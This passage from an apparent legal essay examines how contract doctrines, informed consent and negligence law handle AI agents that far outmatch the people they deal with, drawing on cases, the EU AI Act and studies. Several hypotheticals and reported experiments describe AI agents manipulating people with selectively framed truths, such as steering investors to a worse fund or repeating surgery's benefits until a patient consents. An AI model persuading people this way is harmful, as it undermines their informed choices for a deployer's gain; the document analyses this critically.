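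Some people might argue that adults should have the same right against AI agents. Children can understand many contracts, but adults can still easily lead them into bad ones. If AI agents can lead adults just as easily, the reason for protecting children seems to apply to adults too. The fund experiment also weakens Eisenberg's reason for treating adults differently, because most investors misjudged their own interests when the AI promoted the worse fund.

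The law doubts a child's judgment whoever she deals with, so her contract is voidable even if she made it with another child. But the homeowner judges leases well enough when she deals with a salesman or reads an advertisement. She has difficulty only with a particular kind of counterparty, so a relative test suits her case better than an absolute threshold.

A supporter of the comparison could reply that a person's judgment can vary from one conversation to the next. If 88 per cent of a group choose well alone and fewer than half do so after a short chat, a test of how well they choose alone is a poor guide to how well they will choose in the chat. This is a good reason not to rely on capacity as the only protection, but it does not show that the remedy for children would suit adults.

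Children have parents who can make contracts for them, and they grow up, whereas adults would need the protection for life, and it is not clear who would sign for them. Sellers also respond to the rule by refusing to deal with children or asking an adult to co-sign. A solar supplier whose customers could all cancel at any time would probably stop offering 20-year leases through its agent. The homeowner can get $24,000 worth of panels without paying for them first only because she can make a binding promise.

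### Between every contract and none

All three defences lead to the same dilemma. If a capability gap is enough by itself, people can cancel almost every contract they make with an AI agent, including a fair purchase of a kettle. Investors could also cancel the good choices that the AI adviser helped them make. Stone quotes the contracts scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart's observation that inequality of bargaining power "colours every contractual negotiation to some degree". If the gap never counts, the defences will apply to a salesman who shouts at a customer but not to an agent that gets the same signature by being patient.

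Courts could avoid both results by treating the gap in ability as a reason to examine a contract closely, and then requiring evidence that the deployer used the gap against the customer. Under the sliding scale, a large gap would count as procedural unfairness, but the homeowner would still have to prove that some of the terms were bad. Page 33 would probably qualify, and the 39 per cent might too if a re-run showed that similar people who dealt with a human salesman paid much less.

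This would not help someone whom an agent persuades to pay a fair price for something she has no use for. Undue influence could help her, since it does not always require unfair terms. But the judges in *Odorizzi* insisted that a woman who buys a dress on impulse has to live with her purchase, even if the saleswoman used "all her wiles". To rule for the buyer, a court would need to explain why persuasion by an agent is different. The best support would be evidence that the agent could get almost anyone to buy, whatever they needed, but no experiment has shown that so far.

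The European Union has tried to draw a line by statute. Article 5 of its AI Act bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
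4. The decision causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the *Amadio* rule, it protects people who are weaker than most, so it does little for an ordinary adult.

The main ban has no such limit and does not require the parties to be unequal, so nobody has to decide how large a gap is too large. But Greubel and colleagues call its conditions demanding and doubt that complying with the Act ensures good financial advice. In their experiment, the AI plainly met the third condition by changing many people's decisions. Whether it met the fourth is less certain, because each investor lost little, although the losses of a whole group might count.

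If the homeowner lived in the EU, a re-run of the negotiation could be good evidence for the third condition, and a bill for $53,700 would be significant harm. She would have most trouble with the first two conditions. The agent told her the truth, answered her questions and gave her time, so the supplier would say that the agent had improved her ability to make an informed decision. She would need evidence that the agent chose its true statements to stop her from thinking about the cost. Even then, she would need a rule of contract law to release her from the lease, because the Act provides for fines and does not itself cancel the lease.

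## Deciding whether consent to treatment was informed

The solar supplier could stay silent about most of what it knew, because the law expects buyers and sellers to look after their own interests. But under the doctrine of informed consent, a doctor must tell a patient about a treatment's important risks, and about the alternatives, before the patient agrees to it. Judges designed this rule for people who know far less than the other side, so it should handle a capability gap better than most rules.

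### What a doctor has to tell the patient

The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with severe back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Spence thought that mentioning the risk might scare patients away from surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later.

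Most courts at the time required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the patient's decision to the medical profession. It held that a doctor must disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but need not mention remote risks or obvious ones, such as infection. A doctor can stay silent in an emergency, or if disclosure itself would harm the patient, but not because the patient might refuse.

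American states are still split almost evenly between this test and the older one based on professional practice. Hall (2024) suggests in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* that the two are converging, because doctors now learn to think about what patients want to know.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which can make babies unusually large, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen injured the baby. The judges held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows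 or should know that this particular patient would. They took the second part from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

A patient who sues must also prove causation, meaning that the undisclosed risk occurred and that disclosure would have led to a different decision. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, rather than relying on what an injured patient says she would have done, since her answer is a guess coloured by "hindsight and bitterness". *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) reports that almost every American state now uses this test, and that the jury in Canterbury's own case eventually found against him. The British judges asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would probably have chosen after a discussion free of pressure. She won because her obstetrician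 had testified that she would have asked for a caesarean.

### Why understanding is not required

The doctrine does not usually require the patient to fully understand the doctor's explanation. In *Canterbury*, the judges said that a reasonable effort to explain is enough. Hall, who is helping to draft a Restatement on medical malpractice, reports that the draft takes the same approach, though it calls for doctors to allow for a patient's poor English or difficulty in following an explanation. The British judgment is stricter in tone. It describes the aim as understanding, and a doctor cannot meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature.

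Koch thinks this emphasis on disclosure defeats the doctrine's purpose. Doctors who fear being sued list every risk they can think of, patients can't tell the serious ones from the trivial, and doctors then use the signed form as their defence. She cites a study in which only 9 per cent of more than 3,500 decisions in clinics met the researchers' criteria for informed decision-making. She would keep the duty to disclose and add a requirement that the patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives.

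Hall's practical answer is that courts cannot easily find out what a patient understood during a conversation years earlier, and that a rule that makes doctors pay damages should only set a minimum standard. This was a good answer when testing every patient's understanding would have taken too much of a doctor's time. It is weaker if an AI system can ask each patient a few questions, explain again whatever she got wrong and keep a record for the court.

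### How large a gap the doctrine can survive

Both courts assumed that an expert can explain a medical choice clearly enough for a layman to weigh it. The D.C. Circuit dismissed doubts about this, saying that all but exceptional patients could follow a plain explanation "at least in a rough way". The British judges called it "manifestly untenable" to presume that patients cannot understand medical matters.

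A patient can decide about heart surgery without understanding how the heart works, as long as she knows what might happen to her, how likely it is and what else she could do. A doctor who knew ten times as much could still tell her these things, so greater expertise alone doesn't undermine the doctrine of informed consent. The doctrine works less well if there are too many relevant facts to tell her, if nobody can put the reasons for the treatment into words, or if the person or AI explaining it can predict which true explanation will make her say yes.

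**Too many facts.** Suppose an AI system reads every published study and finds 200 separate complications of an operation, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Few patients would care about any single one. But if the complications are independent, the chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent,

which almost anyone would want to know. The *Canterbury* test covers this case, because it also counts a "cluster of risks" as material. A doctor could give the total and name the worst complications.

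Alternatives are harder to summarize. Hall quotes a California court that worried a duty to explain every possible test would turn routine decisions into a "mini-course in medical science". The draft Restatement therefore requires doctors only to mention the material alternatives and their basic nature, and leaves patients to ask for more. Hall concedes that patients often don't know enough to ask the right questions.

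An AI agent could help by choosing the facts that matter to a particular patient. The judges in *Canterbury* rejected a duty to disclose whatever the individual patient would consider significant, because her doctor could hardly know what that was. An agent that has read her records and talked to her for a week may know it quite well. That would greatly weaken the reason for using an imagined patient as the standard, and a British court could find that the hospital should have known what she cared about. Better technology is more likely to solve this problem than the other two.

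Some AI systems base a recommendation on a pattern across hundreds of measurements, and even their makers may not know which ones mattered. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Glenn Cohen compares such a system with aspirin and with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A doctor can reasonably prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if there is good evidence that it works, but there is no such evidence for the toy. Human doctors cannot always give their true reasons either. Hall quotes research by Charles Lidz and Alan Meisel, who found that much of a doctor's decision-making happens "at a preconscious level".

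A patient can often do without the reasons for a recommendation if she knows the likely outcomes and how reliable the system has been. She needs the reasons more when the recommendation contains a value judgement. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought the obstetrician's preference for natural birth did not seem purely medical. She could tell because the obstetrician had explained her reasoning in evidence. If nobody can say why a system recommends surgery, a patient may not notice that it puts a longer life ahead of avoiding almost any side effect. She may then accept the recommendation as medical advice, although the law leaves that trade-off to her.

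**Explanations chosen to get a yes.** A doctor can say that 90 patients in 100 survive an operation or that 10 die. Both statements disclose the same risk, and an American court would probably accept either. The law has to leave doctors this freedom because they have to describe the risk in some way. The draft Restatement also lets them give opinions and offer comfort.

Doctors have long used this freedom to steer patients. Koch quotes an earlier study by Meisel and Loren Roth, who found that doctors often gave patients information to make them cooperate with decisions the doctors had already made. But a busy doctor uses much the same words with everyone and doesn't know which will work. An AI agent could try different explanations on thousands of patients and learn which works best on each kind of patient. In the index fund experiment, an AI adviser led people towards whichever fund the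 researchers told it to promote, whether it was the better or the worse one.

Informed consent doctrine gives a patient little protection against an agent that mentions a treatment's drawbacks once and its benefits 20 times, because the patient has still heard every material fact. *Montgomery* offers some help. The judges said a doctor may recommend a treatment after making sure the patient knows the considerations for and against each option, and a patient could argue that the agent did not do that. This argument has no firm basis in *Canterbury*.

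### Whether patients should know that AI was involved

Cohen wrote the first detailed analysis of this question in 2020, when medical AI mostly read images and predicted outcomes for doctors. He concluded that American courts would not generally hold a doctor liable for not telling a patient that an AI system helped with a recommendation. Doctors also draw on lectures, journal articles and past patients, and nobody expects them to list these.

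Cohen tested this conclusion against cases that favored the opposite conclusion. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey court held that a patient could sue because he had asked for one surgeon and other members of the practice operated instead. An AI system might be a similar substitute if the doctor adopts its recommendations automatically. In *Moore v. Regents*, California's highest court required a doctor to disclose that he hoped to profit from a patient's cells. That case would be a closer match if a hospital used AI to save money. Cohen also thought a claim would be more plausible if the system was opaque or the doctor lied when the patient asked about it, but he was not sure any of these claims would succeed.

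Courts have since decided few cases on the question, although statutes in some states, including California and Texas, now require notice of certain uses of AI in health care. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that current informed consent doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases. Her exceptions include cases where the patient asks directly and cases where the AI's role is material to the treatment decision. She favours "proportionate transparency", under which doctors explain more when AI has more influence on treatment.

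Patients seem to want to know when AI is used in their care. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite surveys in which 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63 per cent said it was very true that they would want to be told. Only a third trusted health care systems to use AI responsibly. If a fact is material when reasonable patients care about it, these figures are evidence that AI use is material.

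They are less useful for winning a case. Someone who dislikes medical AI in general may still choose the operation it recommends, and an American patient would have to show that a prudent person would have refused. The harm must also come from the risk that the doctor failed to disclose. If a patient knew that surgery could cause nerve damage and then suffered it, learning afterwards about the AI system would not help her case much.

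Mello and colleagues propose that hospitals consider how likely each AI tool is to cause physical harm and how much patients could usefully do if they knew about it. A hospital would ask for consent if both are high, give notice if only one is high, and do neither if both are low. For example, it would tell patients that AI drafted an email, because they might then question something odd in it.

Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticises this proposal on three grounds:

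- Mello and colleagues count on doctors to catch a tool's errors, but they also accept that people tend to defer to machines.
- They argue that patients can't absorb much more information, yet expect some of them to check AI-written notes.
- Hospitals may be unable to judge the risks. In a 2025 survey, only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify new risks from AI.

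The commentary concludes that someone competent to assess these systems should do so on the patient's behalf, but notes that such intermediaries do not yet exist in healthcare and that nobody has measured how well patients understand notices about AI. It adds that disclosure can do harm, since patients rate AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' messages until they learn which ones AI drafted.

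The criticism about errors is the strongest, and it gets stronger as the systems improve, because a doctor is less able to check a system that is usually right when she is wrong. Notifying patients that AI was involved does not fix this, because they still can't tell whether its advice is good. Labels also did little to protect shoppers in the experiment with sponsored books.

Participants in the debate also mostly assume that a doctor stands between the AI and the patient. Mello describes a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs at the patient's request. Doctors check its work at first. A patient in the pilot already knows she is dealing with AI, so whether her consent is informed depends on how well the agent explains the drug.

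### Evidence that AI can narrow the gap

Several trials suggest that AI can explain treatment at least as well as a doctor usually does. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. In one randomised trial, patients who had help from AI understood the risks of their procedure significantly better than patients whose doctor explained them. The table gives other results from the trials.

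| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's understanding before a vasectomy, as rated by the doctor or other provider | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Length of consultation | 7.7 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Anxiety score after consenting to a knee replacement | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Satisfaction with education before the operation | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The vasectomy result is weaker than it looks because the score is the provider's impression, not a test of the patient. Patients and staff also knew who was getting help from AI, which may have affected their ratings. But the review's search ended in February 2025, so all these systems are much less capable than current ones. One study found that ChatGPT had made up 37 per cent of its references, which is little evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform.

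A clearer consent form does not by itself show that patients understand more. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a study in which GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres, reducing the schooling needed to read a typical form from nearly 14 years to about nine. None of the studies of rewritten documents showed that patients understood them better. In a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers thought the simplified text described the risks less well.

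AI can also check what a patient has understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. More than 80 per cent of participants said they understood the trial better after reading the summary, and the questions matched human annotations more than 85 per cent of the time. The model made errors when it went beyond the original form. Questions like these would make Koch's proposal much easier to carry out.

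Comprehension tests would not reveal steering. A patient could answer every question about the risks correctly and still have consented because of how the agent presented them. The trials do not settle this either, since they were meant to help patients understand, not to sell them an operation. They are good evidence of what an AI agent can do for a patient when its deployer wants her to choose freely.

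### A choice between surgery and monitoring

This example uses the same treatment choice as Cohen's, but the facts and figures are invented. A 63-year-old swimming teacher has early prostate cancer. He can have his prostate removed, or have regular tests and be treated only if the cancer grows. The hospital's AI system recommends surgery. An AI agent answers his questions for a week, and then a surgeon who agrees with the recommendation operates.

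| Outcome within ten years, per 100 similar men | Surgery | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer spreads | 4 | 8 |
| Lasting incontinence | 18 | 2 |

For every 100 men treated, surgery prevents the cancer from spreading in 4 and causes incontinence in 16. If nothing else differs, surgery is right for a man who thinks the spread of cancer is more than 4 times as bad as incontinence (16 ÷ 4). The AI system may be unable to explain why it put him in this group of patients. He can decide without that explanation if he has these figures, knows how accurate the system's past predictions were, and understands that the recommendation depends on how he compares the two harms.

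Suppose the agent gives him all four figures on the first day. It then learns that his father died of cancer, and from then on keeps telling him that surgery halves the risk of spread. It could just as truthfully tell him that 92 men in 100 avoid the spread without surgery. He agrees to the operation, and it leaves him incontinent. If he sued under *Canterbury*, he would almost certainly lose, because the hospital told him about that risk. He might do slightly better in Britain if a court held that the agent had not presented the case for monitoring fairly.

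The patient has a better claim if the agent left something out. Suppose surgery often causes slight leakage during exercise, which most patients would not consider important, and the agent never mentioned it. He had told the agent that he taught swimming, but the surgeon didn't know. Under *Montgomery*, the leakage is material if the hospital should have known that he would care about it, so his case may depend on whether the court treats the hospital as knowing what he told the agent.

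He would then have to prove causation. In Britain he needs to show that he would probably have chosen monitoring. In most American states he needs to show that a prudent person in his position would have done so, which is difficult when prudent men could choose either way. To help with both tests, an expert could give some similar men the agent's explanation and others a balanced one that mentioned the leakage. If 80 per cent of the first group chose surgery and only 40 per cent of the second did, that would be good evidence that the explanation changed the decision.

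If the system had recommended monitoring and the cancer had spread, he might have no claim under this doctrine. Cohen notes that some states apply the doctrine only to surgery and other invasive procedures. Hall finds that even courts using the reasonable-patient test usually treat a failure to mention a *more* aggressive option as a matter of ordinary negligence. The draft Restatement would require informed consent for monitoring if the doctor keeps examining or testing the patient. Until courts adopt that rule, patients have less protection against an agent that talks them out of treatment, which a hospital or insurer might want it to do to save money.

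## Deciding whether anyone was careless: the reasonable person

A patient whose doctor never mentioned a more aggressive treatment usually has to sue for ordinary negligence, the tort of harming someone through carelessness. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts apply the same rule to drivers, builders and landlords. They use it mainly for injuries and damaged property, so it is little help to the homeowner, who lost only money on her lease.

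Suppose a landlord heats a block of flats with a gas boiler. Ten years of service records contain signs of a dangerous fault. Nobody reads them, and the boiler explodes and injures a tenant. Her case depends on whether a reasonable landlord would have checked the records.

### A standard that rises with ability but does not fall

The reasonable person comes from an English case about a haystack, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built the stack near his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and people warned him about this for weeks, but he said he would "chance it". The stack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his own best judgement and should not suffer for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal said a rule based on each person's own judgement would vary as much as the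 length of people's feet, so he required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives two reasons for holding people to a common standard of care. The standard lets people rely on strangers to take a certain amount of care without knowing anything about them, and it means courts do not have to investigate each defendant's psychology. The law makes exceptions for children and disabled people, but not for adults who are merely foolish.

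Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person must use whatever superior attention, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgement he has. English courts also hold a defendant to any extra knowledge he has. If Menlove had been a chemist who knew exactly when hay ignites, he would have had to act on that knowledge.

Courts compare professionals with others in the same profession. Under *Bolam* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis.

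So the ordinary person sets a minimum, and ability can only raise it. Many AI agents are strong in the abilities the Restatement lists. If a court treated an agent's memory and attention as the landlord's own, it could expect far more of him than of a landlord working alone.

### Learned Hand's formula

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known method for deciding how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

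B < P × L.

Berz notes that English judges weigh similar considerations, along with the social value of what the defendant was doing, but treat them as a framework rather than a formula.

Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the landlord's boiler has a fault that will explode this year, and that an explosion would cause $2 million of harm. Suppose also that reading the records would reveal any such fault in time to repair it. The expected loss is

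$2,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $1,000.

An engineer would need about 30 hours to read the records, at a cost of $3,000. That is more than $1,000, so a landlord who relies on engineers is not careless if he skips the check. An AI agent can read the same records for $2, so a landlord who has such an agent and doesn't use it is careless, even though the boiler, the records and the tenant are the same.

This result holds even if the agent is not very good at finding faults. If it found only one in every 500 dangerous faults, the check would still save $2 on average, which is what it costs. False alarms matter more. If one check in 20 led to an unnecessary $3,000 inspection by an engineer, the average cost of a check would rise to $152. The check would stop being worthwhile only if about a third of checks raised false alarms.

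The agent is not a legal person, so any carelessness is its deployer's. A landlord who already uses an agent to run the building can't use the excuse that ten years of records are too much for anyone to read. The same goes for every other $2 check the agent could make, so its deployer may have to guard against thousands of dangers that landlords without agents can reasonably ignore.

But the $2 covers only reading. If the agent reports 400 possible faults in one morning, someone still has to decide which to inspect, and that person reads at human speed. A court should include this work in the burden. Otherwise it would set a standard that no human could meet, as Kolt fears.

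### Judging the agent as a person or as a machine

The law professor Ryan Abbott made the best-known proposal for a machine standard in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). It covers AI systems that do jobs people used to do, such as driving. If a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would make the supplier pay only when the system's conduct was careless, rather than for every accident caused by a defect. The system's conduct could be compared with that of the customary, average or safest technology. Once such systems are safer than people and widely available, he would judge people by the machine standard too.

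The choice of benchmark could decide the boiler case. Suppose the landlord's agent read the records and missed the fault. Under a human standard, the landlord might have a good defence, because most landlords would not have paid anyone to read them. If nine out of ten agents on the market would have found the fault, he would lose under an average-machine standard. If only the newest agent would have found it, he would lose only under the safest-machine standard. That standard would be harsh, since a landlord would have to change agents every time someone released a better one.

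In *The Reasonable Person in the Future*, Jeutner (2024) considers proposals to replace the reasonable person with a reasonable robot. He distinguishes software that acts for people without making its own decisions from agents that act autonomously. When software only carries out someone's instructions, a court can judge the person who gave them without imagining a reasonable robot. Abbott's proposal is more useful when an agent chooses its own actions, because there may be no human choice to judge.

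Even then, a machine standard should not replace the human one entirely. Suppose self-driving cars have half as many accidents as human drivers, but occasionally hit a cyclist whom any human driver would have seen. If a court compared the car only with other self-driving cars that make the same mistake, the cyclist would lose her case. Yet she relied on traffic meeting the ordinary human standard, and protecting that reliance is one of the main reasons for having a common standard.

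It would be fairer to require an agent's deployer to meet both standards: the care of an ordinary person, and any further care the agent could take at reasonable cost. This closely follows the existing rule on superior ability. Abbott could object that requiring both would punish companies for replacing dangerous drivers with safer machines, but a company whose cars have half as many accidents would usually have fewer victims to compensate than the drivers it replaced.

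Jeutner also discusses using big data to measure everyone against a personal standard, which would revive Menlove's defence with better measurements. Berz quotes Richard Posner's view that only the cost of measuring individuals justifies a common standard, and AI could greatly reduce that cost. But a personal standard would still leave the neighbour in the cottage unable to tell how careful Menlove was likely to be.

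### What a deployer can foresee

A reasonable person guards only against harm that people can foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines American personal injury claims against AI developers. Foreseeability can matter when a court decides whether the developer owed a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the injury was too remote a result of its conduct.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. Abungu imagines an agent that controls home appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The resident's lawyer would say that anyone could foresee a home agent causing an injury, while the developer would say that nobody could foresee this particular sequence of events. Abungu cites earlier work warning that courts could reach different conclusions about the same accident.

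He argues that developers should not benefit from their systems being hard to understand or predict, because that results from their own choices. They often put performance ahead of making a system's decisions understandable. He therefore proposes that courts:

1. keep existing rules that already favour injured people;
2. accept, when deciding whether a duty exists, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse;
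3. go on examining the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

A developer might reply that nobody knows how to build an equally capable system whose decisions people can follow. If so, opacity is less of a choice than Abungu suggests. His argument probably still works against the developer, who chose to release the system knowing that it was opaque. It is weaker against the landlord, who did not design the agent and may have had no alternative that people could understand.

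English law may already be close to Abungu's position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" support a broad description of the harm. Each accident also makes the next one of its kind easier to foresee. Writing after recent AI cyber incidents, Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

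The problem is different when the agent foresees more than its deployer does. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant. The disinfectant seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and two patients were paralysed. The hospital was not liable because nobody knew in 1947, when the operations took place, that this could happen. Lord Denning said that the court must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

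An AI agent might recognise a danger before human experts do. Suppose the landlord's agent detects the fault from small changes in gas use that no engineer would recognise as a sign of it. If it warns the building manager, the landlord has superior knowledge and has to act on it. If it records the warning where nobody looks, the landlord should usually still lose, because reading an alert takes little effort. Negligence, unlike fraud, covers what a defendant *should* have known, so the tenant need not prove that anyone at the company knew.

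The hardest case is an agent that could have found the danger if someone had asked it to look. A court has to decide whether asking was worthwhile given what people knew before the explosion. The agent's records might help, because they may contain an estimate of P from before the accident. An expert could check whether about 1 in 2,000 of the boilers that the agent rated at that risk failed. Without such a check, the tenant's lawyer could pick the one warning that came true from a list of 10,000 and make the danger look obvious.

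### When people become careless for not using AI

If the landlord has no agent, the tenant has to argue that he should have got one. The classic case on new technology is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand also decided. In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges along the American coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that had led others to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners responsible, because suitable sets were cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

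The same calculation applies to the landlord. Suppose a suitable agent costs $5,000 a year, plus $2 for each boiler. If he owns one building, he would pay $5,002 to prevent an expected loss of $1,000, so he can reasonably do without it. If he owns six, he would pay $5,012 to prevent an expected loss of $6,000, so he probably should buy it. A small landlord who already has an agent for his correspondence might need to spend only an extra $2.

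People have argued most about such a duty in medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require doctors to use diagnostic machines once the machines were clearly better. They worried that doctors would then lose the skill to check the machines. This was mostly hypothetical at the time, but Berz cites a 2025 Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of case studies, while experienced doctors scored less than a quarter as high.

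Berz nevertheless denies that better statistics alone create a duty to use AI. A tug captain could understand a weather report and compare it with the sky, but a doctor may not know why a system has suggested a diagnosis or whether it suits her patient. Berz would impose this duty on doctors only if a suitable institution has endorsed the system and the doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it. They need some of this information before they adopt the system and the rest with each result.

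An invented example shows why averages are not enough. Doctors miss 8 cancers in 100 in every group of patients. An AI system misses 2 in 100 among nine-tenths of patients and 20 in 100 among the remaining tenth. Overall it misses

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 in 100,

less than half the doctors' rate. But a patient in the smaller group is two and a half times as likely to have her cancer missed if her doctor relies on the system. A reasonable doctor would use it for most patients and be wary of it for the rest, which she can do only if someone has published results for each group.

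Berz's case for information before adoption is therefore strong, but the case for requiring an explanation of each result is weaker. Cohen's comparison with aspirin suggests that doctors can sensibly use something they don't fully understand if they know how well it works and for whom. A doctor who ignores a system with excellent results for patients like hers should need a better excuse than the lack of an explanation.

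The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a duty to use AI may arise. Its example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). *Bolam* would protect her if a responsible body of radiologists also didn't use it, but under *Bolitho* a court could reject their practice as illogical. The Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce thinks lawyers might also be liable for not using AI where a careful colleague would have.

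Professionals can also be careless in how they use AI. Clyde & Co note that a doctor risks a negligence finding if she does not understand her AI tool well enough or fails to oversee its output. Ordinary users can be careless too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI's driving route even though she knows it is dangerous and that there is a safer one. A court would probably reduce her damages because she was partly at fault.

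A duty to use a cheap tool is much less demanding than a duty to match it unaided. The six-building landlord can buy an agent even though he could never read as fast as one. Courts can therefore expect more of people as AI gets cheaper without demanding the impossible, as long as courts also ask whether the particular defendant could get and use the tool at reasonable cost.

### What ordinary people think is careless

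In many American negligence cases, a jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and jurors may not judge carelessness the way Learned Hand did. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave 99 people short descriptions of accidents and asked how negligent someone had been for not taking a precaution. He varied how many people normally took the precaution and whether it was cheap enough to be worthwhile. Participants' answers depended much more on how common the precaution was than on whether it was worth its cost.

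Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated this experiment with seven AI models instead of people. He told each model to play 99 invented characters, with details such as age, politics and income, and also ran the experiment without characters. He presented each accident in a new session with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. This produced 5,529 usable answers. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence score, on a 21-point scale, when the models played characters.

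| Change in the story | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of others take the precaution, instead of 10 per cent | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile, instead of too costly | 1.1 (not statistically significant) | 4.41 |

Six of the seven models ranked the two factors in the same order of importance as people did; Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The models exaggerated both effects, roughly doubling the first and quadrupling the second. Arbel concludes that such simulations are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. He would let judges use them to check their intuitions, much as they use a dictionary, but not as the final word.

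His other two experiments, on consent and contracts, also mostly reproduced human patterns. But all three copied published human studies, which may have been in the models' training data. Fresh sessions stop a model from comparing its own answers, but they don't remove the effects of training. A new experiment on people, run after the models had given their answers, would be a stronger test.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how long a traffic stop should take. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers broadly followed the human ones but varied much less. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24.

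The models also tended to favour governments and companies. The median person thought a carmaker should spend 15 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5 per cent. The median person thought the government could reasonably hold an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. The models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The questions gave very little context, so the differences might shrink in a real case with detailed evidence. Still, a tenant suing a property company has good reason to object if the judge asks a chatbot what is reasonable.

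Jaeger's result also applies to the boiler case. If only one landlord in ten uses an AI agent, jurors may excuse the landlord even though the check would have cost him only $2. If nine in ten do, jurors may blame a small landlord even if an agent was never worth buying for him. The standard people face in practice may therefore rise more because AI becomes common than because it becomes cheaper.

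### Whether ordinary negligence law copes

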